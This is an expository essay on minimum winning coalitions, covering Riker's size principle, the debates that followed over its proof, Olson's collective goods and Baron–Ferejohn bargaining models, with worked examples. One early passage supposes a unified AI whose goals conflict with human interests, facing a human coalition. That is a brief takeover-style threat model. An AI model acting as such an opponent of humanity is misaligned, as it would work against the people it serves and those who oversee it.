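# Minimum winning coalitions and the incentives against a coalition of everyone

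## Winning coalitions and the ways they fall short of everyone

The encyclopedia entry *Coalition*, by William M. Downs, defines a coalition as two or more political actors who agree on an objective, pool resources for it and keep in touch while they pursue it. Neighbourhood associations, parties that share a cabinet and states that fight on the same side all fit this definition. A coalition wins if it can decide the outcome whatever the others do, either because it has the votes or because it is strong enough.

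Once a group can win, it has a reason to turn further members away, because they will want something for joining and the group can already get its way without them. In 1962, the American political scientist William Riker argued that people therefore form coalitions just large enough to win, a claim known as the size principle.

Yet some dangers seem to require everyone to cooperate. Greek cities that were at war with one another stopped fighting in 481 BC to face the Persian invasion, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. *The Coalition* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) cites both alliances as precedents for a union of rivals, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. If the opponent were a unified AI (one system, or many acting as one, whose goals conflict with human interests), a human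 group strong enough to win without the others might have the same reason to leave them out.

### Four parties and a quota of 51

In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, party A holds 42, B 28, C 20 and D 10. Each party votes as a block, and 51 votes are enough to win. Game theorists call this a weighted game. It is a type of simple game, meaning that every group of players either wins or loses. *The topology of simple games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) puts one condition on simple games, which is that a winning coalition must still win if it gains members. The paper uses "coalition" for any subset of the players, even a single one, and "grand coalition" for the set of all players.

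Four parties make sixteen subsets, counting the empty one. Eight of them win:

| Coalition | Seats | Members it could lose and still win | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + D | 52 | none | minimal, and the minimum by seats |
| B + C + D | 58 | none | minimal |
| A + C | 62 | none | minimal |
| A + B | 70 | none | minimal |
| A + C + D | 72 | C or D | oversized |
| A + B + D | 80 | B or D | oversized |
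| A + B + C | 90 | B or C | oversized |
| A + B + C + D | 100 | any one party | oversized (grand coalition) |

The other eight hold fewer than 51 seats and lose. A minimal winning coalition is one that would stop winning if any one member left, and this parliament has four: 42+28, 42+20, 42+10 and 28+20+10. An oversized coalition has at least one member it does not need. The test applies to members one at a time. A coalition of A, B and C would still win without B or without C, but it would lose without both, or without A. The grand coalition could lose any one party and still win, even A, because the other three have 58 seats.

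A minimal winning coalition can still be large. A and B form one with 70 seats, 18 more than A and D. The *minimum* winning coalition is the smallest of the minimal ones, measured by either seats or number of parties. By seats, it is A and D, with 52. By number of parties, three coalitions that include A tie for smallest. Improta (2023) notes in *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe* that Gamson and Riker counted seats and Leiserson counted parties.

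The literature uses "minimum" and "minimal" inconsistently. Gianluca Damiani (2026), in *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*, quotes Riker's principle as a claim about "minimum" winning coalitions, while Improta quotes the same sentence with "minimal". Improta also defines a minimal winning cabinet as the smallest number of parties that together secure a majority, which taken literally would exclude the coalition of B, C and D. The two terms describe the same coalitions when all players have equal votes. If ten players have one vote each and six votes win, every minimal winning coalition has exactly six members and is therefore also a minimum one.

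Seat numbers also exaggerate the differences between B, C and D. Any one of them can bring A to the quota of 51, and a coalition without A needs all three, so D with its 10 seats is as useful a partner as B with 28. *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting* (2011) makes the general point that weights can mislead, since the list of winning coalitions determines everything about a weighted game. In a more extreme example from *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015), four parties have 47, 46, 5 and 2 votes, again with a quota of 51. Any two of the first three can win, so the party with 5 votes is in the same position as the party with 47. The party with 2 votes appears in no minimal winning coalition. Theorists call such a player a dummy, and any winning coalition that includes it is oversized because the other members could win without it.

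### What a coalition is worth

A and D win with 52 seats on their own or 80 with B, so nothing so far gives them a reason to keep B out. They have a reason only when there is something to divide.

Game theorists describe what there is to divide with a characteristic function, v(S), which gives the total payoff each coalition S can secure for itself. In a simple game, v(S) is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one, but in other games it can be an amount of money or a number of ministries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book Riker drew on, derived these payoffs by assuming the worst case. As Damiani explains, they treated everyone outside the coalition as a single opponent and took v(S) to be what the coalition could still get in that two-sided contest.

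Suppose that the winners in the four-party parliament take a prize worth 60 and the losers get nothing. Then v(S) is 60 for each of the eight winning coalitions and 0 for the rest. The payoffs always add up to 60, so one party can gain only what others lose, as in any zero-sum game. They add up to zero if we measure each party's payoff against an equal share of the prize, which is 15. If A and D win, they are together 30 above their equal shares, and B and C are together 30 below. If B, C and D win, they are together 15 above, and A is 15 below. If all four govern together, the coalition is worth 0, because no party is left outside to win anything from. The same holds in every zero-sum game, which is why Riker could treat a coalition of everyone as worthless.

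The characteristic function gives a coalition's total but not how the members split it. Members can divide it through side payments, which are transfers between players that attract or keep a partner. For example, A might promise D 25 of the 60, a ministry, or a vote on a bill D cares about. Martin Shubik, the game theorist who refereed Riker's manuscript in 1961, pointed out that side payments need not be money. He also objected to Riker counting threats as side payments, because he considered a threat part of a player's strategy.

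How parties split the prize also determines which measure of coalition size matters. If they share equally, each gets 30 in a coalition of two and 20 in a coalition of three, so they should care about the number of partners, not their seats. If they share in proportion to seats, a party with s seats in a coalition of T seats gets 60 × s/T, so every member wants T to be as low as possible. A then gets about 36 with B, 41 with C and 48 with D. D gets 11.5 with A and 10.3 with B and C together. A and D therefore do best with each other, in the winning coalition with the fewest seats.

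### Spoils and shared benefits

Suppose there are ten equal players, any six of whom can win, and the prize is again 60. Six winners get 10 each. If they admit a seventh, each gets about 8.6, and if they admit all ten, each gets 6. The seventh member's share comes entirely from the first six, and he adds nothing because six were already enough to win.

This reasoning applies to spoils, the part of the gains that members divide, but not to a shared benefit, which each member enjoys in full however many others enjoy it too. Suppose that winning means getting a flood wall, and that living behind it is worth 10 to each player. A coalition of six gains nothing by keeping the other four players out, because each member gets 10 either way. If the wall costs 60 to build, the six would much rather include the other four, because splitting the bill ten ways instead of six lowers each member's share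 from 10, which would cancel the whole benefit, to 6.

The economist Mancur Olson drew nearly the same distinction in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), calling the two kinds of gain exclusive and inclusive collective goods. Firms that keep prices high seek an exclusive good, because customers will buy only so much at that price and each firm's sales reduce what the others can sell. A lobbying association seeks an inclusive good, because any number of people can join without necessarily reducing what the others get. Olson insisted that the kind of good depends on what the group wants, not on who belongs to it. The same firms will try to keep competitors out of their market but enlist all the support they can find when they want a tariff. Trade unions preach working-class solidarity but also write apprenticeship rules that keep newcomers out of particular trades.

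Most shared benefits get crowded at some point. Olson argued that existing members will still welcome new ones if the newcomers' dues at least cover what the existing members lose from the crowding.

Olson concluded that Riker's argument applies only to zero-sum situations, and he thought it unfortunate that Riker had applied it to military alliances. He seems right about protection, which one ally can enjoy without taking it from another, but less obviously right about the territory and reparations that allies divide after winning. Most alliances involve both kinds of benefit to some degree.

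One difference between Olson's exclusive goods and the spoils of a vote is that a parliamentary majority can keep ministries from the parties it has beaten, but a cartel cannot stop a firm that refuses to sign from selling at the high price. That firm can keep expanding until it has taken the whole benefit. The firms therefore want as few competitors as possible in the industry, but they need nearly all of those that remain to join the agreement. Any one of them can then hold out and demand most of the gain in return for signing.

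The four-party parliament shows the same effect if the quota rises from 51 to 91. The largest coalition of three parties has 90 seats, so only all four together can win. The grand coalition is then minimal, and D can bargain as hard with its 10 seats as A can with its 42. Whether a coalition of everyone is oversized therefore depends on how much strength it takes to win. Where it is oversized, the size argument gives its members a reason to shrink it only to the extent that they are dividing spoils.

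### Exclusion, free riding and defection

A coalition sometimes stops short of everyone because of exclusion, in which insiders keep out or expel someone who would like to belong. For example, B asks to join the government of A and D, and they refuse because B would want ministries. The size principle concerns exclusion.

A free rider, by contrast, stays out by choice because others will contribute, and the insiders would be glad to have him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards the cost of producing it, and gives the example of a person who keeps polluting because his own share of the pollution is too small for anyone to notice. Olson suggested that this sort of reasoning could help to explain why large countries pay a disproportionate part of the costs of NATO and the United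 Nations, and why neutrality appeals to small ones. He expected the problem to grow with the size of the group, and he quotes David Hume, though he says Hume's reasoning was somewhat different from his own. Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, because each will look for a pretext to leave the work to the rest. Free riding requires a benefit that reaches people who have not contributed to it, so there is little room for it in a contest purely over spoils, where B gains nothing by staying out of the government of A and D.

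A coalition can also lose members through defection, when a member leaves to join the opponent or a rival coalition. Suppose A and D have agreed to split the 60 equally. B and C, who stand to get nothing, can offer D 36 and keep 12 each. D gains 6 by switching, and B and C can give D the promised share because the three of them have 58 seats, enough to win. A defector does more damage than a member who drops out. If D abstained, A would have 42 seats and B and C would have 48, so neither side would reach 51. If D changes sides, A faces a winning coalition of 58.

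These cases look alike because in each the coalition is smaller than it could have been. To tell them apart, one has to find out who refused whom. The distinction matters because the remedies differ and can interfere with each other. Olson observed that associations supplying a shared benefit sometimes try to make membership compulsory. That is a sensible response to free riders, but it gives insiders who are dividing spoils no reason to admit people who already want to join. A bigger share of the spoils may stop a wavering member from defecting, but it also leaves less for the others, who then have a stronger reason to expel him if the coalition could win without him.

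## Riker's size principle and the dispute over its proof

Riker stated the size principle in two forms in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), and Damiani quotes both in *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*. The first is a theorem about zero-sum games with any number of players, according to which "only minimum winning coalitions occur" if the rules allow side payments and the players are rational and have perfect information. The second, which Riker regarded as a sociological law, is a prediction that people in social situations resembling such games will create coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger".

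The word "believe" makes the law less strict than the theorem. The theorem rules out a government with ten more seats than it needs, but the law allows one if its leaders feared that ten of their own members might stay away from a vote.

### What each condition does

Under the zero-sum condition, each new member leaves a coalition with one fewer player to win from. Riker thought the condition fitted elections, votes, and disputes that the people involved regard, rightly or wrongly, as pure conflict. His one limit was that the winners could not treat the losers so badly that the losers would rather leave the group than accept defeat. Shubik told the publisher that Riker relied on the condition too heavily and that much of the analysis would hold without it.

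Side payments let a leader recruit the members he needs. Riker assumed that leaders have a limited supply of favours, so they have a reason not to use any on members they don't need. With perfect information, a leader also knows when he has enough members and can stop recruiting.

Riker's textbook source on rationality, by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, defined rational people as those who choose what they prefer. Riker found this definition empty because any choice would satisfy it. He also rejected the idea that politicians maximise power, which he thought too vague and unsupported by evidence. "What the rational political man wants, I believe, is to win", he wrote. He thought that elections, markets and wars reward people who behave this way, so that their behaviour shapes these institutions, though he did not think everyone behaves this way.

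How large a coalition should be depends on what its leader wants. The economist Anthony Downs had assumed that parties maximise votes, which would give a leader no reason to stop recruiting, whereas a leader who only wants to win can stop at the quota.

To prove the theorem, Riker looked at how the value of a winning coalition changes as it grows. He argued that if the value falls or stays the same, rational players will reject any coalition above the minimum size in favour of a smaller one. If the value rises to a peak and then falls, he ruled out only the sizes beyond the peak. He made this argument largely in words, and it did not impress Morgenstern, who had been consulted about the manuscript by Princeton University Press. Morgenstern advised against publication and complained that even the outline of game theory was "full of misunderstandings and gaps".

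### Poor information and oversized coalitions

Riker knew that many winning coalitions are larger than they need to be, and he blamed this mainly on poor information. He imagined a game with 101 players in which 51 are enough to win. Two blocs have 48 loyal players each, and the other five are uncommitted, so each bloc needs three of the five. Neither bloc knows what the other has offered or whether a player who has said yes will keep his word. Riker concluded that a bloc should make offers to four or five of the uncommitted players. He predicted that the worse the information, the larger the coalitions leaders will try to form, and the more often the winning coalition will exceed the minimum.

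The effect can be large. Suppose that each player who gets an offer accepts with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A bloc that needs three more members and approaches only three players gets all three about 51% of the time. If it approaches four, it gets at least three about 82% of the time, and if it approaches all five, about 94%. But with five offers, it gets four or five new members, and so an oversized coalition, about 74% of the time.

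Damiani objects that Riker never explained why a bloc should not make better offers to just three players. The answer depends on how much better offers raise each player's probability of accepting. If concentrating the money raised that probability to 0.95, all three players would accept about 86% of the time. That is better than making four offers with a 0.8 probability of acceptance each, but worse than making five such offers.

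The information effect also makes the law hard to test. Researchers can attribute an oversized coalition to uncertainty, and a minimum winning coalition might have formed for reasons unrelated to Riker's. Riker therefore looked at coalitions of nearly everyone, whose leaders cannot doubt that they have more members than they need. If the principle is right, these leaders should try to get rid of some.

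Riker's main example was the United States after the War of 1812, when the Federalist party virtually disappeared and almost every politician belonged to the Democratic-Republicans. The party split into factions, and when Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, he inherited a following that nearly everybody claimed to belong to. Riker interpreted Jackson's quarrels with his own side as an effort to reduce this following to a useful size. He gave a similar explanation for why wartime alliances break up after victory.

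Riker also used the presidential election that the House of Representatives decided in 1825. Each of the 24 states had one vote, so 13 were enough to win. In his reconstruction, John Quincy Adams had 9 states, Jackson had 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay had 4 each. Clay was no longer a candidate, but he could transfer his support. Adams and Clay together had exactly 13, Adams won, and Clay became Secretary of State. Clay and Jackson would have had only 11, and adding Crawford would have given them 15 but split the rewards three ways.

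The numbers fit the principle closely. But Clay was hostile to Jackson anyway, and Riker admitted that local and personal reasons could also account for what the politicians did. A few episodes that Riker picked himself are weak evidence for a law, and the case for the principle in 1962 rested mostly on the theorem.

### Butterworth's five-player game

In 1971 the political scientist Robert Butterworth published a counterexample, which Damiani works through in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*. Five equal players are in a zero-sum game that any three of them can win. A coalition of three is worth 30, a coalition of four is worth 20, and a coalition of all five is worth 0. If the members of each coalition share equally, and the players outside it do too, the payoffs are as follows:

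| Size of winning coalition | Its value | Each winner gets | Each loser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 10 | −15 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | −20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no losers |

Riker's argument, in its simplest form, starts with a coalition of players 1, 2, 3 and 4. If players 1, 2 and 3 expel player 4, each one's payoff rises from 5 to 10. They need nobody's permission, because three players are enough to win.

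Butterworth pointed out that expulsion would take player 4 from 5 to −15, so he can offer to pay each of the other three 6 points to let him stay. They would then get 11 each, more than the 10 they would get without him. He would be left with 5 − 18 = −13, which is still better than −15, so nobody in the coalition would want the expulsion. Any payment of more than 5 and less than 6⅔ to each partner has the same effect.

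Butterworth thought Riker was partly right. He proposed replacing the size principle with a limit on how many players can gain. In his example only three players gain, as Riker would expect, but the winning coalition has four members because one of them is willing to belong at a loss. Here a member uses side payments to avoid being thrown out, whereas in Riker's account leaders use them to bring members in.

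Riker replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. His *Comment on Butterworth* (1971) objected that giving 11 to each of three players values a coalition of three at 33, when it is worth 30 under the rules of the game. This objection seems mistaken, because the three players receive 33 as members of a coalition of four, whose payoffs add up to the correct value of 3 × 11 − 13 = 20. The extra 3 points come from player 4, and the other three receive them only if he stays in the coalition.

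### Shepsle's diagnosis

Kenneth Shepsle, in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1974), thought Riker and Butterworth had both left out a step in their arguments. A claim that players will settle on a particular coalition needs a solution concept, an exact rule for which outcomes count as stable. Riker had said he was using von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but neither he nor Butterworth had connected his argument to it.

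Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution concept, the stable set, is a set of imputations, which are lists of payoffs that distribute the whole total and give each player at least what he could get alone. One imputation dominates another if some coalition prefers it and can secure its own part of it. In a stable set, no imputation dominates another, and every imputation outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

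In the stable set that Shepsle used for the five-player game, three players get 10 each, and the other two split a loss of 30 in any way that leaves each losing between 10 and 20. Butterworth's outcome, in which players 4 and 5 lose 13 and 20, is not in this set. Their losses total 33, but as a pair they can limit the total to 30. Player 5 can therefore suggest that player 4 leave the coalition of four and join him, with player 4's loss falling to 12 and player 5's to 18.

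This does not yet prove Riker right, because different coalitions can produce the same payoffs. For example, the imputation (10, 10, 10, −10, −20) is in the stable set. Players 1, 2 and 3 might have formed a coalition worth 30 and left the other two to split the loss unevenly. Or players 1 to 4 might have formed a coalition worth 20, with player 4 accepting a loss of 10 to belong. Shepsle therefore needed a test that takes account of who is in a coalition with whom, and he borrowed one from the bargaining set, a solution concept that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced in 1964.

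The bargaining set, which Stéphane Airiau explains in *The Bargaining Set*, is based on objections and counterobjections. One member of a coalition objects to another by proposing a different coalition that excludes the second member and in which some members would gain and none would lose. The second member can counter by proposing a coalition that excludes the objector. This coalition must give each of its members at least what they have now, or what the objector promised them if that is more. An outcome is stable if every objection has a counterobjection.

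Suppose players 1 to 4 have formed a coalition with payoffs of 10, 10, 10 and −10, and player 5 is outside with −20. Player 4 objects to player 1 by proposing a coalition with players 2 and 5, worth 30, in which they get 15 each and he gets 0. All three would gain. Player 1 must then find partners without player 4. With players 2 and 3, he needs 15 for player 2, 10 for player 3 and 10 for himself, a total of 35, but a coalition of three is worth only 30. A coalition with players 3 and 5 would need the same total, one with players 2 and 5 would need more, and a coalition of four without player 4 is worth even less than 30. Player 1 has no counterobjection, so the original coalition of four is unstable.

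A coalition of three whose members get 10 each does better. If player 2 objects to player 1 and proposes a coalition with players 4 and 5, player 1 can make them the same offer and take player 2's place, because he now needs no more than player 2 does. Shepsle found that the only outcomes in the stable set that passed his tests were those in which three winners share the gains equally and two losers share the losses equally. This result supported Riker, but only for this one game.

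Shepsle still concluded guardedly that some forces "drive winning coalitions toward minimal size, but fail to keep them at that point". His reply to a further comment by Butterworth, *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), helps to show why. A player shut out by four others can try to form a new coalition of three with two of them. He has 30 points to bargain with, the 20 he would otherwise lose and the 10 he could expect as a winner. But the same move works against a coalition of three. A loser at −15 can offer two of the winners 12 each and keep 6 for himself, and all three gain. The new coalition is also a minimum winning one, so players may keep changing partners while the size stays at three.

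### A proof, and what it assumes

Richard McKelvey, a former doctoral student of Riker's, and Richard D. Smith produced a more general proof in 1975. They thought Shepsle's approach was basically right, but criticized him for treating the bargaining set as part of the stable set, which is valid only under certain conditions, and for allowing players to object to members of other coalitions.

Damiani reports that their proof depends on a condition called coalitional rationality, which requires that every subgroup of a coalition's members get at least what it could secure on its own. In the five-player game, this condition rules out a coalition of four. Any three of its members could get 30 by themselves, so they must get at least 30 inside it. The coalition is worth 20, so the fourth member gets at most −10. The same reasoning applies to each of the four members, so each gets −10 or less,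 and their payoffs cannot add up to 20.

Payments like player 4's do not keep the coalition of four together. With payoffs of (11, 11, 11, −13), players 1, 2 and 3 have no reason to expel player 4, as Butterworth observed. But players 1, 2 and 4 receive a total of only 9, and they could have 30 if they expelled player 3. Paying all three partners protects player 4 from being expelled by them, but it gives him a reason to join two of them in expelling the third.

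McKelvey and Smith extended the result to every symmetric game (one in which a coalition's value depends only on how many members it has) where value per head falls as a winning coalition grows beyond the minimum. If m players are enough to win, the m worst-paid members of a larger coalition get, on average, no more than that coalition's value per head. This is less than they would get per head in a coalition of m, so they would do better by forming their own coalition. The argument also rules out a coalition of everyone in the five-player game, since its three worst-paid members cannot get more than 0 in total.

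In simple games, where a coalition either wins or loses, McKelvey and Smith found an exception. A winning coalition that meets their condition must either be minimal or contain members who would do just as well outside it. In the four-party parliament with its prize of 60, A, C and D could govern together. But A and C could take the whole prize without D, so D must get nothing, and A and D could take it without C, so C must get nothing either. The coalition therefore meets the condition only if A takes all 60. A coalition of all four parties cannot meet the condition however it divides the prize. B, C and D can win together, so A must get nothing. But then B, C and D would each need the whole 60, or A could join with one of them to take it.

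An unnecessary member can remain in a winning coalition if he takes none of the spoils, because Riker's argument against extra members applies only when they reduce the other members' shares.

The proof is mathematically valid, but its main condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition requires that every subgroup get what it could secure alone, so a large coalition cannot survive when a smaller one would give its members more. Shepsle acknowledged, after McKelvey pointed it out, that the size principle follows immediately from this condition. Aumann and Maschler had imposed it in their early work on the bargaining set, but Shepsle noted that later work relaxed it. The condition is plausible when members can regroup quickly and without loss, but less so when expelling someone takes time or means breaking a promise in front of other partners.

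McKelvey and Smith never published the paper, and Damiani suspects the result looked too simple and too purely mathematical. But Riker took up the approach in *The Minimum Winning Coalition* (1977), where he cited the bargaining set and thanked Smith for showing him its relevance.

### Losers who can organise

In Butterworth's game, two losers who act together lose 30 in total, but if each acted alone they would lose 20 each, or 40 in total. When a coalition of three admits player 4, it isolates player 5, who loses 20 instead of 15. Those 5 extra points make Butterworth's deal possible. Players 1 to 4 gain 20 in total if they stay together, but only 15 if three of them win and player 4 is among the losers.

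Norman Frohlich, in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions* (1975), argued that only minimum winning coalitions will form if the losers have nothing to gain by forming coalitions among themselves, but that larger ones are possible in all other games. If the value of a coalition of three rises from 30 to 40 and the rest of the game stays the same, two losers lose 40 together, the same total they would lose apart. Player 4 will lose 20 if the others expel him, so he will pay to stay only if it leaves him with more than −20. Since a coalition of four is worth 20, the other three would then get less than the 40 they can have without him, so they turn him down.

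Frohlich also considered what happens when several potential losers bid against one another. In the original game, if either player 4 or player 5 buys his way in, the other loses 20. Each therefore has a reason to outbid the other until the successful bidder is hardly better off than the one left out, and the three winners could then collect almost 40. Players 4 and 5 would do better if both refused to bid and lost 15 each, but each would have to trust the other not to make a private offer. Losers who can organise therefore give the winners a reason to admit one of them, but they may also be able to prevent this by sticking together.

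Russell Hardin reached a similar conclusion in *Hollow Victory* (1976). For symmetric games, he found that Riker's argument guarantees minimum winning coalitions only if every member of every losing coalition gets no more than he could get alone. He called these games supersymmetric and considered them a very restricted class. In one of his examples, a coalition of four has payoffs of 26, 26, 26 and −28. The first three would form a more valuable coalition by themselves, but expelling the fourth would leave them worse off because they would lose what he pays them.

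Few games may meet Frohlich's and Hardin's condition, but an important one does, a vote over pure spoils. When six voters out of ten divide a fixed prize, the other four get nothing whether they organise or not. The condition fails when the losers can protect something by acting together, such as an opposition that can delay bills if it is united or defeated states that can hold a border jointly but not separately.

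Hardin also doubted that the principle applied to large bodies, where Riker and his co-author Peter Ordeshook had thought it would be most useful. A senate of 100 members has about 10³⁰ possible coalitions, and unless the game is symmetric, each could have a different value. Real legislatures are often asymmetric. As Shepsle observed, a majority without the support of the relevant committee will usually not win.

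David Koehler had argued that the size principle explained roll-call votes in the United States House of Representatives. Hardin thought the figures overwhelmingly contradicted it. He estimated from Koehler's data that the winning side's average share of the vote was probably near 74%, when just over half is enough to win, and he noted that more than a fifth of House votes were nearly unanimous. Votes in Congress cannot disprove a theorem, so he inferred that the House does not generally play the kind of game the theorem describes. His figures are weaker evidence against the idea that only a few players gain, because a member may vote with the majority without getting anything for it.

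Hardin was also sceptical of David Rohde's study of the Supreme Court, which looked for the principle in the number of justices who sign a majority opinion, where five of nine are enough. The raw figures did not support the principle, so Rohde separated the cases that threatened the Court from those that did not, a division Hardin called subjective. Unanimous opinions were more common than chance would predict when the Court was under threat. In the other cases, bare majorities were more common than chance would predict, but oddly, so were groups of eight and nine.

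By 1995 the claim had become more modest. *When Is Size a Liability*, by Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, described the size principle as a prediction for zero-sum games "that satisfy certain conditions". The remaining claim is that there is pressure towards small coalitions. This pressure is strongest when members are dividing a fixed prize, know how many of them it takes to win and can regroup freely, and when the losers gain nothing by organising. Even then, it does not determine who will win. It weakens if members are unsure of their numbers, if an unwanted partner can pay to stay or asks for nothing, or if a new member adds more than he takes.

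## Bargaining models in which a proposer buys the fewest votes needed

In Riker's theory, any player can make an offer to any other at any time, so losers can keep trying to break up a majority. Noncooperative bargaining models restrict this freedom with a procedure that sets out who proposes, who votes and what happens if a proposal fails. Theorists then work out what each player should do at every step.

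David Baron and John Ferejohn published the best-known of these models in 1989. A legislature with an odd number of members, n, divides a fixed prize by majority vote. As Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) explain in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, a random draw gives each member the same chance, 1/n, of making the first proposal. Under the closed rule, members vote on it immediately and cannot amend it. If it fails, a new draw picks a proposer, who may be the same person, and this continues until a proposal passes. Members cannot make side payments, so a proposer can attract votes only by offering shares of the prize.

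The discount factor, d, is the fraction of the prize's value that remains after one more round, so if d is 0.9, a failed vote reduces the prize's value by a tenth. It can represent impatience or the chance that a member will still be in office for the next round.

### What a vote costs

Baron and Ferejohn looked for a stationary equilibrium, in which members act the same way whenever they face the same situation, regardless of earlier rounds, and nobody can gain by acting differently.

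Suppose that every proposal passes at once. The members are identical, so before the draw each expects 1/n of the prize. If a proposal fails, they face the same prospect one round later, which is worth d/n to each of them now. A member will therefore accept only a share of d/n or more. The proposer has his own vote and needs (n − 1)/2 others. He offers d/n to that many members, offers nothing to the rest, and keeps 1 − d(n − 1)/(2n). He has no reason to make a proposal that would fail, because waiting is worth only d/n to him too.

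With five members and d = 0.9, a vote costs 0.9/5 = 0.18. The proposer buys two votes and keeps 0.64, and the other two members get nothing. The partners have no reason to refuse. A partner who defeated the proposal would have a one-in-five chance of becoming the proposer and keeping 0.64, a two-in-five chance of getting 0.18 as a partner, and a two-in-five chance of getting nothing. That averages 0.2, which is worth 0.18 after discounting for the delay.

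The coalition is as small as Riker would expect, but its members do not share equally as they did in Shepsle's solution. The proposer gets more than three times as much as each partner because partners who reject the offer might be left out of the next one. The members left out cannot break up the majority with a counteroffer because they have to wait for the draw to pick them as proposer. If a rival were bidding for votes at the same time, extra votes could be worth buying. The outcome also depends on the losers accepting the result of the vote, which they might not do where no voting rules bind anyone.

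Without the assumption of stationarity, any division of the prize can be an equilibrium if there are at least five members and d is greater than (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)), according to the class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011). For five members, this threshold is 0.875, which the example meets. The members could agree to split the prize equally, vote down any other proposal and leave out whoever made it. The notes give two objections: new members would not know whom to punish, and a member who gains nothing by punishing might not bother. The first objection has little force in a small group whose membership never changes.

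### Which partners the proposer chooses

The proposer in the example can choose his two partners from four colleagues. That makes six possible pairs, and each costs 0.36. The model therefore predicts how many partners he will have and what he will pay them, but not who they will be.

Theorists usually assume that the proposer chooses his partners at random, but fixed preferences can lead to the same price for a vote. If the five members sat in a circle and each proposer chose the two colleagues on his left, every member would be chosen by two others, the same as the average under random choice, and a vote would still cost 0.18. If everyone preferred the same colleague, however, that colleague could expect more from the next round, so his vote would cost more and proposers would have a reason to choose someone else.

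This freedom does not affect members' expected payoffs when the prize is fixed. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, credits Hülya Eraslan with showing in 2002 that expected payoffs in the stationary equilibrium are unique for any quota, even if some members are more patient than others or more likely to propose.

Expected payoffs may not be unique when the size of the prize depends on who is in the coalition. Evdokimov constructs a three-player game in which proposals always pass at once but more than one set of expected payoffs is possible. He shows that in games without delay this can happen only if some proposer is indifferent between several coalitions. He also gives a condition that restores uniqueness in such games, roughly that members can substitute for one another. A government meets this condition if its value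 depends on assigning its members to the ministries that suit them best.

A proposer may also pass over the most useful partners. Evdokimov cites work by Casas, Gonzalez-Eiras and Loeper in which some members add a fixed amount to the prize and others add nothing. If that amount is small relative to the rest of the prize, a winning coalition can include members who add nothing and leave out some who would add something. This is presumably because productive members expect more from later rounds, so the proposer must offer them more to join.

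### When everyone has to agree

Changing the quota changes how many votes the proposer has to buy, but not the share of the prize needed for each vote. With five members and d = 0.9, every member can expect a fifth of the prize on average under any quota, so the proposer always has to offer 0.18 of the prize for a vote.

| Votes needed | Partners, at 0.18 each | Members left out | Proposer keeps |
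|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.28 |

Under unanimity, the proposer must buy every vote, so the minimum winning coalition is the grand coalition, as it was in the four-party parliament with a quota of 91.

Unanimity also lets a member hold out for more. Under majority rule, the proposer can replace a partner who demands 0.25 with a colleague who will accept 0.18, but under unanimity the proposer needs every vote. If the proposer believed that a member would reject anything below 0.25 in the current round, he would give that member 0.25, because he would still keep 0.21 and could expect only 0.18 if the proposal failed. In the model, nobody would believe such a threat, because a member who is offered 0.18 gains nothing by refusing, but real negotiators can seldom be so sure what their colleagues will accept.

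The value of refusing also depends on who proposes next. Suppose whoever refuses makes the next proposal. To accept, each of the other four members then needs 0.9 of a proposer's share, instead of 0.9 of an average share. If the proposer keeps x, then x + 4 × 0.9x = 1, so he keeps about 0.22 and the others get almost 0.20 each. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) gives the general formula for the proposer's share, 1/(1 + d(n − 1)), where n is the number of members and d is 0.9 in this example.

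In theory, a group reaches agreement immediately under either majority rule or unanimity. In 2013, Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested this with 48 participants in groups of three, who lost a tenth of the prize with each failed round. Unanimity made the bargaining last longer, according to *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020), which collected the data from all the majority-rule experiments on the model up to 2018. A second study by Miller and Vanberg found that proposals were less likely to pass in groups of seven than in groups of three.

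Delays can occur even if nobody is stubborn. Suppose each partner accepts a reasonable offer with probability 0.8, independently of the others. In a group of five, a proposal that needs two partners passes 64% of the time, but one that needs all four passes only 41% of the time. Unanimity protects members from exclusion, but it also makes more rounds fail.

### Amendments and larger coalitions

Baron and Ferejohn also studied an open rule, under which a second draw picks another member after the first proposal. That member can either endorse the proposal, which brings it to a vote, or offer an amendment. If he offers an amendment, the members choose between the two versions, and the winner becomes the standing proposal in the next round.

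Under the open rule, a proposer who pays only two of his four colleagues has an even chance that the draw will pick someone he left out, who will amend the proposal. Paying a third or fourth colleague makes an amendment and the resulting delay less likely, so the open rule can lead to larger coalitions.

Whether the proposer gains by including the extra member depends on how much value is lost to delay. In Baron and Ferejohn's model with five members and d = 0.8, the proposer still includes only two partners under the open rule. Each partner gets 0.24 and the proposer keeps 0.52, compared with 0.16 and 0.68 under the closed rule. The coalition is the same size under both rules, but under the open rule the division is more equal and the first proposal has only a 50% chance of passing.

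Baron and Ferejohn had assumed that anyone who would vote for a proposal would also endorse it, but Britz and Gersbach found that this does not always hold. A member might prefer to amend a proposal if he gets the chance, and still vote for it if someone else has endorsed it, because rejecting it would mean starting again. A member needs a larger share to endorse a proposal than to vote for it, since by endorsing he gives up the chance to propose a division that favours himself. A proposer may therefore offer a few members enough to endorse his proposal and others only enough to vote for it.

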